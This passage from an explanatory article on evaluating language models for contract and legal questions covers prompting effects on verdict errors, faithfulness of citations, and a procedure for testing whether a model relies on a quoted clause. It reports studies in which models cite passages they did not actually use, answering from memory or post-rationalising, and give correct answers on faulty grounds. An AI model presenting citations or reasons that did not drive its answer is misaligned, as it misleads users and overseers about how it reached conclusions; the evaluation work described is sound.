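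A user who can't retrain a model or see its scores can still change the prompt. The contract prompt in *LegalDrill* tells the model to cite each relevant clause, quote or summarise it, and explain how it affects the answer before concluding "yes" or "no". The user can then search the contract for any quoted words to catch invented clauses.

It is less clear that such prompts help with unusual answers. *LAMUS* (2026) tested how well models sort sentences from American court opinions by their role in the argument, a task where always choosing the most common category scores 62 percent. Step-by-step prompting raised one version of Llama to 76 percent, but of the three best methods, this one had the largest gap in performance between the common category and the rare ones. The other two methods used fine-tuned models, so the step-by-step reasoning may not have caused the gap. A weaker legal model's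 accuracy fell from 60 percent with a direct question to 29 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

Jeong and Lee's tests on rewritten Chinese cases show how prompts can move errors from one group to another. They asked Qwen-2.5-7B for a verdict in four ways:

| Prompt | False guilty rate | False acquittal rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.64% | 70.36% | 100.00% |
| Three legal stages | 17.86% | 78.21% | 96.07% |
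| Extracted facts | 56.07% | 21.79% | 77.86% |
| Both | 53.21% | 3.93% | 57.14% |

The three stages alone mostly produced more acquittals and left the sum close to 100 percent, which is what a model that ignores the case would score. Extracting the facts helped the model tell the two groups apart. Combining extraction with the three stages helped more, but the model leaned towards guilty verdicts. Adding the role of defence lawyer shifted the balance back towards acquittal.

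Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better. Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested reasoning models on finding important differences between a case and its precedents. The models consistently used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones, so a long explanation is no sign of a correct answer. Thinking longer may not have made the answers worse, though, since hard questions could have caused both the extra computation and the mistakes.

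A model can give a correct answer for faulty reasons. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of six open models on four kinds of rule-based decision, including contract questions from ContractNLI. In one example, a model rightly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline, even though the deadline had been waived. The correct reason is that the claim isn't covered.

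On average, 40.2 percent of correct answers had missing or inconsistent grounds, though the standard is strict and can count a short but valid argument as incomplete. Explicitly asking for every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered that share by only 2.0 percentage points in free prose and 1.3 in structured fields. Accuracy hardly changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, but even the best model had incomplete grounds for about a quarter of its correct answers.

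### Did the quoted clause determine the answer?

A model can cite a real, relevant clause that it chose only after settling on an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. To test for it, the researchers took statements the model Command R+ had made and inserted them into random documents. The model then cited those documents in 12 percent of 936 cases.

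Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They found a fact, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had received, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the new date had used the passages, while one that repeated the old date had answered from memory.

Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the testable claims came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of those claims, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting the claims from memory, even though the passages now contradicted them.

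Most answers followed the altered text. *MemoReason* also reports that models do worse on documents with invented facts but rarely fail by repeating the real answer. But a changed date is easier to follow than a reversed refund policy, and the models Abbas and colleagues tested are now old.

Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory more often when the new date was further from the original. It did so in 4.6 percent of cases when the new date was two to five years away, and in 16.3 percent when it was more than a century away. This is another reason to use believable clauses in tests. The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B, often reported the altered date but added that the source appeared to be wrong. A contract model that did the same would be useful, because it would report an unusual clause and tell the customer to check it.

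A tester can check whether a quoted clause determined an answer by reversing the clause's meaning and asking again. If the model quotes the reversed clause but gives the same answer, the clause didn't determine the answer.

### Choosing a model to read contracts

Someone choosing a model should find out whether its threshold is wrong or it isn't using the text before paying for a repair.

1. Make about 100 counterfactual pairs from real contracts, with reversals in both directions and questions where "yes" favours each party. Ask a lawyer to confirm the answers.
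2. Ask the model about both versions and record how far ahead it puts the company's answer. Do the same after some harmless rewording, for comparison.
3. Compare the two leads in each pair. If they are 2.6 and 0.2, the threshold is probably wrong, and subtracting the midpoint of 1.4 puts both on the right side. If they are 1.5 and 1.5, the model didn't use the clause.
4. If the threshold is wrong, estimate one correction from half of the pairs and test it on the other half. Then adjust it for how common each answer is in the contracts that customers will actually bring.
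5. If the model didn't use the clause, check that the clause was in the text it received. Try other answer words, a shorter excerpt and a prompt that asks for the clause first. If the leads still don't move, choose another model or train this one on more natural examples of the unusual answer.
6. Test the repaired model on unedited contracts from companies that played no part in the earlier steps, and score it separately for each party.

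Some providers show only the model's answer, not its scores. In that case, the tester can compare documents that clearly contradict the usual answer with documents that contradict it less clearly. A model that changes its answer only for the clear ones is reading the document but favors the usual answer. If the model never changes its answer, the tester can't tell whether it ignores the document or reads it but very strongly favors the usual answer. If a new prompt doesn't help, the tester should choose another model.
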